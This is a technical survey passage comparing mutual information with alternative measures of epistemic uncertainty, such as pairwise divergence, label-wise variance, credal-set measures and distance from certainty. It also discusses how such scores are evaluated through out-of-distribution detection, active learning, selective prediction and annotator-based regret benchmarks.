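Researchers have proposed several replacements for mutual information, and most fix one fault while leaving or creating others. Comparing predictions with one another does not rely on their average, but it can give an infinite score. Variance does not depend on where a belief lies, but it nearly vanishes for rare labels. Measures based on credal sets give complete ignorance the highest possible score, but a single outlying prediction can determine their value.

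### Comparing predictions with one another

Mutual information compares each prediction with the average. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that the average may be a prediction the learner has already ruled out. Someone who knows that a coin has two identical sides predicts heads with probability one half, for instance, but gives no weight to a fair coin. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore draw two first-order distributions, Θ and Θ′, independently from Q and measure how far apart they are. The expected pairwise divergence is

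K = E[D(Θ‖Θ′)].

Andrey Malinin had already used this quantity to describe the diversity of an ensemble. It equals the mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, M = E[D(p̄‖Θ)], which swaps the two distributions inside the divergence. The proof has three steps:

1. Write out the divergence and average it. Because Θ and Θ′ are independent, K = E[Σ Θₖ log Θₖ] − Σ p̄ₖ E[log Θₖ], with the sums running over the labels.
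2. Subtract Σ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ from the left-hand term and add it to the rest, which leaves K unchanged.
3. The left-hand part is now H(p̄) − E[H(Θ)], the mutual information. The rest is Σ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ − Σ p̄ₖ E[log Θₖ], the reverse mutual information.

For a uniform Q on [0, 1], the two parts are 0.193 and 0.307 nats, so the pairwise divergence is 0.5 nats.

The objection to the average depends on which distribution represents the truth. Schweighofer and colleagues treat each network as the predictor and the average as the truth, and under that interpretation mutual information does rest on a false assumption. But the same formula can also be interpreted as the expected regret of reporting the average, which does not assume that the average is true.

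Dropping the average also has a drawback, because the resulting measure can be infinite. Suppose nine of ten networks give a photograph a 1% chance of showing a dog, and the tenth gives it zero. Whenever Θ is one of the nine and Θ′ is the tenth, the divergence is infinite, so the average over all pairs is infinite too. The mutual information is only about 0.001 nats. It stays finite because the averaged prediction gives some probability to every label that any network allows. If all ten networks gave "dog" zero probability, that label would add nothing to either measure.

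Classifiers usually output very small probabilities instead of exact zeros, but the pairwise divergence is then sensitive to how small they are. If two networks are each 99.9% certain of a different label, the divergence is 3.4 nats. If they are each 99.9999% certain, the divergence doubles to 6.9 nats, while mutual information only rises from 0.685 to 0.693 nats. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists boundedness among the properties that govern numerical stability, and mutual information is bounded.

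Schweighofer and colleagues defend the infinite value that the pairwise divergence gives for the coin with two identical sides, arguing that a learner that commits to "always heads" and then sees tails has observed something it considered impossible. They reject the idea that a uniform Q should score highest instead, because it concerns how many models are possible and not how much their predictions differ. The measure therefore doesn't answer Wimmer and colleagues' complaint that mutual information gives conflict a higher score than ignorance. It also depends more strongly than mutual information on where a belief lies. Moving two equally weighted hypotheses from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1 raises the pairwise divergence from 0.041 nats to infinity.

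Critics also object that very different second-order distributions can have the same mutual information. For example, a uniform Q and an even split between 0.2 and 0.8 both have 0.193 nats. Pairwise divergence is higher for the uniform distribution, at 0.5 nats compared with 0.416 for the split. Variance ranks them the other way, with 0.083 per label for the uniform distribution and 0.09 for the split. Any single-number measure will give some different distributions the same score, so ties alone are a weak reason to replace mutual information.

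Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, propose nine measures instead of presenting one formula as the right one, as they did before. The predictor can be one chosen network, the average of the plausible networks, or a network drawn at random, and the same three options can substitute for the unknown truth. Someone who has downloaded a single network, for example, can measure its average divergence from the other plausible networks. In speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts text for a large one to check, the large model can serve as the truth. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the model that makes the predictions, and note that only the average guarantees a finite score when used as the truth.

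In this scheme, the choice of predictor also changes the aleatoric part, which is the entropy of whatever makes the prediction. With a uniform Q and a randomly drawn network as the truth, the total is 1 nat. This splits into 0.5 nats aleatoric and 0.5 epistemic if a random network makes the prediction, and 0.693 aleatoric and 0.307 epistemic if the average makes it. The 0.193 nats that move from epistemic to aleatoric are the mutual information.

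### Measuring variance label by label

Sale and colleagues (2024) treat a problem with many labels as a series of yes-or-no questions. Let Yₖ be 1 if label k occurs and 0 otherwise. Adding up the variances for all the labels gives

Σ Var(Yₖ) = Σ E[Θₖ(1 − Θₖ)] + Σ Var(Θₖ),

where the left-hand side is total uncertainty and the terms on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic parts. With two labels, both questions have the same variance. It is 0.083 for a uniform Q and 0.25 for an even split between 0 and 1, so the summed scores are 0.167 and 0.5.

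The main gain is that variance satisfies axiom A5, because it does not depend on where a belief lies. Variance also improves the aleatoric part, which equals Σ μₖ(1 − μₖ) minus the epistemic part, where μₖ is the average probability of label k. Shifting a belief towards equal probabilities raises the sum and leaves the epistemic part unchanged, so the aleatoric part rises, as axiom A4 requires. Sale and colleagues' label-wise version of entropy guarantees a rise only in total uncertainty.

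Their theorem states that the variance measures satisfy every axiom they list, except that A2 holds only for total uncertainty. This slightly overstates the result, because total variance, like total entropy, stays the same under a mean-preserving spread and so fails the strict version of A3.

Label-wise variance violates A2 more severely as the number of labels grows. With K labels and a uniform Q, the summed variance is (K − 1)/[K(K + 1)], and its largest possible value is (K − 1)/K, so a learner that knows nothing gets 1/(K + 1) of the maximum score. For two labels this is a third, compared with 28% for mutual information. For ten labels it is 9%, compared with 16%, and for a thousand labels it is 0.1%, compared with about 6%. The objection that mutual information underrates ignorance therefore applies more strongly to variance when there are many labels. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient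 Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts label-wise variance partly because it avoids axiom violations, but variance satisfies A5 and still violates A2.

A score for each label can also be more useful than one overall score. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on scans of patients with lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer and of people without malignant tumours. For one scan, epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that a doctor could label more examples of only those two diseases. On their benchmarks, variance did about as well as entropy, and they do not claim that it performs better overall.

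In their 2023 preprint, Sale and colleagues let each label have its own weight, so that disagreement about a dangerous disease can count for more. The weights also change where aleatoric uncertainty is greatest. With three labels and double weight on the third, the maximum is at probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) instead of equal thirds. This violates Axiom A4, which Sale and colleagues consider desirable because equal probabilities are no longer the natural centre.

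Variance and mutual information both ignore any order among the labels. If one network is certain that a borrower's credit is "poor" and another is certain that it is "excellent", both measures give the same score as they would if the two networks were certain of "good" and "very good". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) addresses this with a different set of yes-or-no questions that reflects the order.

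### Correcting the variance for rare labels

Because variance nearly vanishes for rare labels, Toure and Stephens divide each label's variance by twice its average probability. They derive this correction by expanding the entropy around the average prediction. Each term of the negative entropy, p log p, depends on a single probability and has a second derivative of 1/p, so there are no cross terms between labels. Keeping only the quadratic part gives

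I(Y;Θ) ≈ Σ Cₖ nats, with Cₖ = Var(Θₖ)/(2μₖ).

For a label with an average probability of 1%, Cₖ can reach 0.495, which is 50 times the largest possible variance.

Mutual information can also be divided exactly among the labels, where the share of label k is E[Θₖ log(Θₖ/μₖ)]. Toure and Stephens mention this version but do not adopt it, because it also shrinks for rare labels. At an average probability of 1%, the exact share is at most 0.046 nats, less than a tenth of the largest possible Cₖ. In such extreme cases, most of the extra weight on rare labels therefore comes from approximation error rather than from mutual information itself.

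That error can be large. If every network assigns probability 1 to one of two labels, the sum of the Cₖ is 0.5 nats however the networks are split between the labels. But the true mutual information is only 0.008 nats if one network in a thousand differs from the rest. If ten networks each assign probability 1 to a different label, the approximate epistemic part even exceeds the total uncertainty, because the sum is 4.5 nats while the mutual information and the total entropy are both 2.3.

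Toure and Stephens supply a warning for such cases, based on the next term of the expansion:

ρₖ = |E[(Θₖ − μₖ)³]| / [3μₖ Var(Θₖ)].

They treat the approximation as unreliable when this ratio exceeds 0.3. The ratio is about 333 for the one dissenter in a thousand, so the test correctly flags this case. But the ratio measures only skew. For an even split between 0 and 1, the third moment and the ratio are both zero, yet the approximation gives 0.5 nats where the exact value is 0.693.

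Another score, proposed for cases where the warning does apply, rises only when networks differ in how they divide probability between a safe label and a critical one. In grading diabetic eye disease, it would rise if some networks predicted a mild case and others a severe one, but not if they disagreed between two mild grades. In the experiments, however, the quality of the approximate posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

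### When the outcome is a number

In regression, the usual alternative to mutual information is the variance of the networks' predicted means. In *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (2025), Bülte, Sale and colleagues adapt the axioms to regression and find faults in both measures. The paper appeared at UAI in 2026.

They first object that entropy can be negative for a continuous outcome. If a length has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, its entropy is −0.88 nats. Expressed as 10 centimetres, the same noise has an entropy of 3.72 nats. Aleatoric and total uncertainty therefore depend on the unit of measurement, and so does the epistemic share of the total. The objection applies to aleatoric and total uncertainty but not to mutual information, which is never negative and doesn't change with the unit.

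Variance has the opposite weakness, because it does not capture disagreements that leave the mean unchanged. If networks agree on the mean but not on the amount of noise, their epistemic variance is zero. Bülte and colleagues say this violates the axiom that only complete certainty about the first-order distribution should score zero. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) also warns that variance is an incomplete summary. For example, one network may predict an outcome close to either −1 or 1, while another predicts a single broad peak with the same mean and variance. Their epistemic variance is zero even though their mutual information is positive.

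Mutual information also depends on the noise the networks predict, while the variance of their means does not. Suppose two networks forecast temperatures of 20 and 21 degrees. The variance of these means is 0.25 whatever the noise. If both networks predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, one reading would almost certainly reveal which is right, and mutual information is 0.693 nats. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees, one reading would reveal almost nothing, and mutual information is about 0.001 nats. Variance is suited to judging how far the forecast might move, while mutual information helps in deciding whether to take a reading.

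The 2025 preprint contains an error that affects its conclusion about entropy. It computes total uncertainty as the entropy of a single distribution with the averaged parameters, but the average of several Gaussian predictions is usually not Gaussian. If two equally weighted networks predict means of −10 and 10, both with a noise variance of 1, the preprint's formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 50 nats, although their mutual information cannot exceed 0.693 nats. The formula measures the predictions' average divergence from the Gaussian with the averaged parameters, which is an upper bound on mutual information and can be far above it.

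One of the preprint's objections still applies after the correction. Bülte and colleagues find it counterintuitive that adding the same constant to every predicted noise variance changes the mutual information. For example, if two networks agree on the mean but predict noise variances of 1 and 2, adding 10 to both variances lowers the mutual information. Rescaling the outcome doesn't affect mutual information, so in this case it depends only on the ratio of the variances, which falls from 2 to 1.09. But it is much harder to tell from data whether the variance is 11 or 12 than whether it is 1 or 2, so the lower score is reasonable for anyone who cares about the information in an observation.

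They conclude that variance satisfies more of their axioms and is easier to interpret. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, propose a family of measures instead. The user chooses a kernel, a function that compares pairs of outcomes, and this choice determines properties such as the measure's sensitivity to extreme values.

### Sets of predictions instead of distributions

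All of these formulas start from Q, so none of them can distinguish a person who knows nothing about a coin from one who drew it from a box of coins with evenly spread biases. Credal sets can represent that difference. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a learner that starts with many priors instead of one, updates each on the data, and keeps all the resulting predictions. The person with the box needs only one prior, which predicts heads with probability one half. The person who knows nothing may accept every prediction from 0 to 1.

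The generalised Hartley measure scores how much probability such a set leaves uncommitted. Its formula is

GH = Σ m(A) log₂|A| bits,

where the sum runs over all groups of labels A, |A| is the number of labels in the group, and m(A) is the probability that the set assigns to the group without dividing it among the members. Suppose the probability of heads lies between l and u. At least l must go to heads and at least 1 − u to tails, which leaves u − l for the pair. The pair has two labels, so the score is simply u − l bits. It is 1 bit for the whole range, the highest possible value, and 0.4 bits for any interval of length 0.4. The measure therefore satisfies both A2 and A5 for two labels.

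A common way to build the set is to treat each prior as two imaginary tosses and vary how many were heads. After n real tosses, the interval has length 2/(n + 2), so the score falls from 1 bit to 0.167 bits after ten tosses, whether the coin landed heads ten times or five. But the modeller chooses the number of imaginary tosses, and with four instead of two, the score after ten real tosses would be 0.286 bits.

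The example of the person with the box also shows a weakness of the representation. Their set contains a single prediction, so its score is zero, even though a few tosses would teach them a lot about this particular coin. This happens because averaging over each prior before forming the set discards the disagreement that mutual information measures.

If the set comes from an ensemble instead, the score depends only on the extreme predictions. Nine networks that predict 0.5 and one that predicts 0.9 give a score of 0.4 bits, the same as five networks at each value. Adding a network can raise the score but never lower it, so a single badly trained network can determine the result.

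Shaker and Hüllermeier also describe a score that subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest, with the lowest entropy serving as the aleatoric part. If the set contains the true distribution, the lowest entropy is a lower bound on the noise, which conditional entropy is not. But the score depends heavily on where the predictions lie. It is 0.12 bits for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.97 bits for the interval from 0.6 to 1, while mutual information changes far less. The score also requires the set to include all mixtures of its members. Otherwise, a set with only the predictions 0 and 1 would score zero, because both entropies are zero.

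Shaker and Hüllermeier note that the Hartley measure has a sound axiomatic basis, but that nobody has found an equally well-founded extension of entropy to measure the aleatoric part of a set's uncertainty. Researchers therefore have to obtain one part by subtraction.

Another option is to measure the size of the set directly. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier asked in a 2023 paper whether a credal set's volume is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. With two labels, the volume is the length of the interval, and it agrees with the Hartley measure. With three labels, it can mislead. Suppose the set for a photograph rules out "bird" but allows any split of probability between "cat" and "dog". The set is then a line from "certainly cat" to "certainly dog", which has no area, so its volume is zero, although the Hartley measure is 1 bit. Volumes also shrink quickly as labels are added. With ten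 labels, halving a set in every direction leaves 1/512 of its volume.

### Distance from certainty

Jiménez and colleagues mention another family of measures, based on the distance from Q to a reference set. For epistemic uncertainty, a natural reference set contains every Q that puts all its weight on one first-order distribution. The score is the Wasserstein distance from Q to this set, which is the least work needed to turn Q into one of its members, where work means the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.

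With two labels, moving all of Q's mass to the median of θ requires the least transport, so the score is the average distance from that median. This is 0.25 for a uniform Q and 0.5 for an even split between 0 and 1. Shifting a belief does not change the score, so A5 holds. But some changes that widen a belief also leave the score unchanged. If Q is split evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.2. Moving each hypothesis up or down by 0.2 with equal probability more than doubles the mutual information, but the score stays at 0.2.

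### How the scores compare

The table shows the measures for a learner with a uniform Q and for one that is certain the coin has two identical sides. The set used for the Hartley measure contains every prediction to which Q gives weight.

| Measure | Uniform on [0, 1] | Half at 0, half at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.193 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.307 nats | Infinite |
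| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.5 nats | Infinite |
| Variance, per label | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Per-class approximation, summed | 0.167 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Distance from certainty | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.693 nats (1 bit) | 0.693 nats (1 bit) |

Every measure that uses the weights in Q ranks the coin with two identical sides above the uniform distribution, and the Hartley measure gives a tie, so none of them makes the uniform distribution the sole maximum. A measure of the kind that Goring and colleagues propose, based on the size of the region where Q concentrates, can make it the sole maximum, but would give two isolated points a score of zero because they have no length.

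The next table compares the main proposals when there are two labels. None of them meets the last two requirements, because different situations can produce identical predictions. A formula that uses only the predictions cannot show which data are available or whether every network has learned the same error.

| Requirement | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence | Label-wise variance | Per-class approximation | Hartley measure | Distance from certainty |
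|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Q scores higher than the uniform one (A2) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Widening a belief around the same average never lowers the score (weak A3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Widening it always raises the score (strict A3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shifting a belief leaves the score unchanged (A5) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score is always finite | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
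| Ignorance and known frequencies get different scores | No | No | No | No | Yes, with several priors | No |
| The score shows whether more data from the same source would help | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| The score rises when all networks make the same mistake | No | No | No | No | No | No |

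## How can one tell whether an epistemic score is any good?

No single test can show whether an epistemic score is good, because the best score depends on the test. The three most common tests are detecting out-of-distribution inputs, choosing data to label (active learning), and abstaining from risky predictions. Paplhám and colleagues show that the true regret of a prediction, which mutual information is meant to estimate, is generally not the ideal score for any of them. They compare scores with the regret itself, using images that many people have labelled. Their ranking of fourteen methods by this comparison had little in common with the rankings from out-of-distribution detection and active learning.

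Researchers rely on indirect tests because most datasets have only one label per input. They cannot tell from the label "cat" whether everybody would call the photograph a cat or four people in ten would call it a dog, and the regret of a prediction depends on which is true.

### What each test calls for

To test out-of-distribution detection, researchers mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from a foreign source and check whether the foreign ones get higher scores. The usual metric, AUROC, is the probability that a foreign input scores higher than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the ideal score is the density ratio

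p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

which compares how common the input x is in the foreign source and in the training source. Suppose the two sources differ only in that 20% of the foreign photographs and 1% of the training photographs were taken at night. Every night photograph then has a ratio of 20. The ratio does not involve the labels or the loss, so a detector could be ideal without any ability to tell cats from dogs. It also stays the same however much training data the model gets, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink.

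Researchers test a score in active learning by retraining the model on the labels the score selected and measuring its accuracy. The ideal score for choosing one more label is the expected error reduction, which is the average drop in loss over all inputs after retraining. Regret describes only the current model's error at one input. Suppose a model has a regret of 1 bit on a kind of photograph that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, and 0.05 bits on a kind that makes up one in ten. If a single label could correct either fault, correcting the rare one would lower the average loss by 0.0001 bits, and correcting the common one would lower it by 0.005 bits. Mutual information is the ideal score for learning as much as possible about the parameters from one label, which is a different aim. It may not be ideal for choosing a batch of labels, because the highest-scoring inputs may all teach the model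 the same thing.

Selective prediction lets a system decline some inputs, and researchers measure the average loss on the rest. The ideal score for this test is the total expected loss, since a wrong answer adds the same loss whether chance or ignorance caused it. Hofman and colleagues prove this for a common metric that averages the loss over every number of accepted inputs. With three inputs, the metric adds up the loss on the first one accepted, the average loss on the first two, and the average on all three. The first input has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33, so the expected sum is smallest when the system accepts inputs in order from lowest expected loss to highest. Hofman and colleagues conclude that it is questionable to judge epistemic scores by this test, as some of their own earlier papers did.

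### Abstaining when the data are insufficient

In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) describe a task for which an epistemic score is ideal: a system should decline to answer an input only if it has learned too little about it. The penalty is a fixed amount δ for declining and the regret for answering. The best answer is the ordinary Bayesian prediction. If E is the expected regret of that prediction, the system should answer whenever E is at most δ. With logarithmic loss, E is the mutual information.

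Such a system would answer "one half" for a coin it has tossed ten thousand times, because nobody could make a better forecast. For a coin with a uniform Q, it would decline if δ were below 0.28 bits. An ordinary selective predictor would treat the two coins alike, since both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

Franc and Paplham offer this as a reply to Wimmer and colleagues, whose axioms may not suit the task of using regret to decide when to abstain. Their reply is sound under logarithmic loss, but their theorem, like any argument from expected regret, guarantees nothing for a model with a poor prior.

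They illustrate the theorem with 3,000 random cubic curves and noise that grows from left to right. A score based on epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with few training points, when most of it was epistemic. With more points, it was mainly noise and did no better than a score based on noise alone. The model knew both the noise and the distribution of the curves, so the theorem already guaranteed the outcome on average. The epistemic score was a variance rather than mutual information because the loss was squared error.

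### Weighing risk against regret

A user may want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on the inputs a system accepts. Paplhám and colleagues ask which rule then accepts the most inputs. Their unified selector theorem states that the best rule always accepts an input when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ,

where A is the true noise at that input and E is the true regret. The user's two limits determine the threshold τ and the weight λ, which lies between 1/2 and 1.

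The loss at an input is A + E, so a limit on loss penalises A and E equally. A limit on regret adds a further penalty to E alone, so E never has less weight than A, and λ is at least 1/2. Setting λ to 1/2 gives ordinary selective prediction, and setting it to 1 gives abstention by regret. The theorem assumes that ties are negligible, which fails for zero-one loss because many predictions have a regret of exactly zero.

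Suppose annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one photograph, and the network gives each label 50%. The noise is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. All the annotators label a second photograph "cat", but the network gives "cat" only 55%, so the noise is zero and the regret is 0.60 nats. Selective prediction rejects the ambiguous photograph first, while abstention by regret rejects the clear one first. If a score weights regret by λ and noise by 1 − λ, the order changes when λ passes about 0.54.

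Paplhám and colleagues also built a regression problem with one input variable in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the data. For each ideal score, they marked the 20% of inputs that the score would reject or send for labelling. They measured the overlap between two scores as the number of inputs marked for both, divided by the number marked for at least one. The overlap was 0.26 between total risk and regret, at most 0.01 between total risk and any other score, and at most 0.35 for the remaining pairs.

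One of the scores was the exact mutual information, computed from a model that could represent the true curve. But the inputs it marked as uncertain were mostly not those with high true regret. The difference comes partly from the loss, since the regret was measured in squared error, and partly from chance, since a prediction can be accurate even where the model has few data.

### Measuring regret with many labels per image

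Paplhám and colleagues use the share of annotators who chose each label in place of the true label probabilities. If 45 of the 50 annotators of a CIFAR-10H image chose "cat" and a network gives "cat" a probability of 55%, the network's regret is 0.29 nats under logarithmic loss and 0.245 under Brier loss. Its regret is zero under zero-one loss because its most probable label is also the one most annotators chose.

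One way to test an epistemic score is to accept the inputs with the lowest scores first and record the average regret as more are accepted. The area under this curve is then rescaled so that 0 corresponds to the best possible order for that network and 1 to a random order. Without the rescaling, an accurate network could have a small area even if its score were useless.

They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, using the same network architecture for all of them and training on one label per image. The foreign images came from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10H, and from four very different collections. For active learning, each method started with 1,000 labels and selected 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. They ran similar tests on DCIC, a suite of image collections from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and on APPA-REAL, a set of face images with several people's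 guesses of each person's age.

The table shows the rank correlations between two tests' rankings of the methods. Where it gives two values, the first is for similar foreign images and the second for very different ones. The DCIC column gives the median over the five collections on which the regret ranking was stable.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and out-of-distribution detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
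| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Out-of-distribution detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret in two separate training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With only fourteen methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.54 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the exact size of the low correlations means little. But separate training runs gave similar regret rankings, so unstable measurements cannot explain why the correlations are low.

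Some methods move many places in the ranking. The next table gives their ranks out of fourteen on CIFAR-10H. DDU scores an input by how rare its internal representation is in the training data, and SWAG samples networks from a distribution fitted to weights saved late in training.

| Method | Detecting CIFAR-100 images | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
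| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Variational inference | 9 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The evidential network ranked first at ordering its own errors under logarithmic loss, but those errors were so large that its area before rescaling was the worst of all, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. Someone choosing a complete system would therefore prefer the ensemble. The evidential network's aleatoric and epistemic estimates also had a rank correlation of 0.999, so it hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty, even though it identified regret best.

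CIFAR-10H is a poor dataset for testing that separation. For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate ranked predictions by log-loss regret better than the epistemic estimate did. With the deep ensemble, the rescaled area was 0.478 for mutual information and 0.450 for conditional entropy. Total risk and regret had a rank correlation of 0.99 on these images, so any score that ranks predictions well by risk also ranks them well by regret. This also explains why selective prediction and the regret test agree so closely.

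The two tests can give different rankings when networks learn from the annotators' full distributions instead of single labels, because more of the remaining risk is then noise. On Treeversity#6, one of the DCIC collections, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. A method that estimates noise and regret well separately should have an advantage there, since it could weight the two estimates to suit the user, as the selector theorem prescribes. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs. Combining a method's two estimates typically reduced this shortfall by only 9% compared with its better single score, even though they chose the weights on the test images. On Pig, another collection where risk and regret differ, the reduction was 4%. These small reductions are better evidence that the methods separate noise from regret poorly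 than a high correlation between the two estimates is.

Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to choose training labels. On DCIC, this did about as well as random choice or worse, and ordinary scores such as entropy generally did better than regret. On APPA-REAL, regret beat random choice by 2.8% or 7.5%, depending on the type of training label, but ordinary scores generally did better there too. A method could therefore estimate regret perfectly and still look mediocre in an active-learning benchmark.

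### Matching the measure to the task

Rankings of methods reflect both the formula and the networks. Hofman and colleagues isolate the effect of the formula by computing measures based on logarithmic, Brier and zero-one loss from the same predictions.

For selective prediction, they use their theory to recommend total uncertainty under the same loss that the user will incur. They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the type of forest cover from map data. When the user's loss was zero-one, the matching measure was clearly best, with an average loss of 0.204 compared with 0.217 for the Brier measure and 0.234 for entropy. For the other two losses, the matching measure was practically tied with another one. They conclude that the experiment confirms the theory, which is fair for zero-one loss, but the other results barely test it.

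Mutual information was the best measure for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in an experiment with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The experiment used three other datasets as the out-of-distribution inputs and obtained predictions with dropout, a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations, but its lead over the Brier measure was only 0.004 to 0.013. The method used to obtain predictions mattered more than the choice between these two measures. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution dataset, changing from dropout to an ensemble raised the AUROC for mutual information from 0.829 to 0.860, while changing from the Brier measure to mutual information raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.860. The zero-one measure reached only 0.762 with the ensemble, because it ignores disagreements that leave the most probable label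 unchanged.

The same insensitivity may help in active learning if the goal is accuracy. Hofman and colleagues report that the zero-one measure needed the fewest labels on handwritten digits and on two sets of medical images. They argue that a new label is most useful where plausible predictions favour different classes. The benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues weakly supports this. On CIFAR-10, the zero-one measure beat the log-loss measure for seven of the nine methods where the two differed, but most of the gaps were no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

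### What annotator disagreement can stand for

Annotators' votes describe how people label an image rather than the object itself, so they are the right reference for a system that should predict people's labels. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat even if half the annotators choose "dog", and each person in APPA-REAL has one real age however much the guesses vary. Careless annotators also add avoidable noise to the votes.

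Measured regret also depends on the number of votes per image. If two labels are equally likely and a network predicts their probabilities exactly, its true regret is zero, but its measured regret averages about 0.01 nats with fifty random votes and about 0.12 nats with five. Small regrets are therefore hard to measure on datasets with only a few votes per image.

This regret also does not separate ignorance due to scarce data from other sources of error. Paplhám and colleagues compare each network with an ideal predictor that can represent any distribution, so the regret includes errors from limited architectures and imperfect training. In their active-learning runs with random labels, the mean regret on CIFAR-10H fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different procedure still had a regret of 0.34 nats. Adding data removed much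 of the regret, but the experiment does not show how much of the remainder further data could remove.

### Regression data with known uncertainty

Wizgall and colleagues object to defining epistemic uncertainty as regret against a single truth, because a prediction can have zero regret by luck. They instead average the regret over every truth that remains plausible given the data. With a uniform Q and squared loss, predicting 0.5 has an average regret of 0.083. Predicting 0.7 adds 0.04, the squared distance from the best prediction, for a total of 0.123.

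Wizgall and colleagues can calculate this average because their regression datasets have known posteriors. For all 17 methods they tested, the epistemic estimates matched the spread of plausible functions better than they matched the full average regret, so they tended to miss the extra term for a bad prediction, which comes from the predictor's own bias. The estimates matched the regret against the single true function poorly.

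That last result also applies to the annotator benchmarks. Even exact Bayesian inference would not rank the actual regrets perfectly, because no learner can detect when it has been lucky. Regret against one truth is still a reasonable target for comparing scores, because it is the regret a user incurs and luck should partly average out over thousands of images.

### Can out-of-distribution tests count for or against mutual information?

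Wizgall and colleagues tested whether out-of-distribution detection could replace comparison with known uncertainties as a way to evaluate epistemic scores. They trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wines and used the epistemic scores to pick out red ones. Red wines differ so much from white ones in these measurements that distance from the training data alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.98. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on this task as they did against the known uncertainties, with a concordance of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no association.

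They then kept only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data. The concordance fell to between 0.49 and 0.64. The deep ensemble rose from sixth place to first. A Gaussian process method, among the best at estimating the known uncertainty, fell from second to ninth. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine could still separate them with an AUROC of 0.95, so the measurements did differ between the two.

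The researchers conclude that out-of-distribution detection cannot directly measure the quality of epistemic estimates, because which methods do best depends on the out-of-distribution data used. This is right, but the distance-matched test may also have exposed a real weakness. The true uncertainty was higher for the red wines than for the white ones, but the two best methods gave both nearly the same scores.

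Out-of-distribution tests are even less informative about the formula for mutual information. Suppose the two-button box has a third button that nobody has pressed but that, according to the manual, always lights the red lamp. The button is out-of-distribution, but a learner that trusts the manual has a mutual information of zero, which is correct. A detection test would count this as a failure. A score that only counted how often each button had been pressed would pass, although it contains no information about the lamps.

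Poor results in out-of-distribution detection, like the good results of Hofman and colleagues, therefore do not settle whether mutual information is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who needs to detect unfamiliar inputs can still use this test to choose a score, provided that the out-of-distribution inputs in the test resemble the ones the system will meet.
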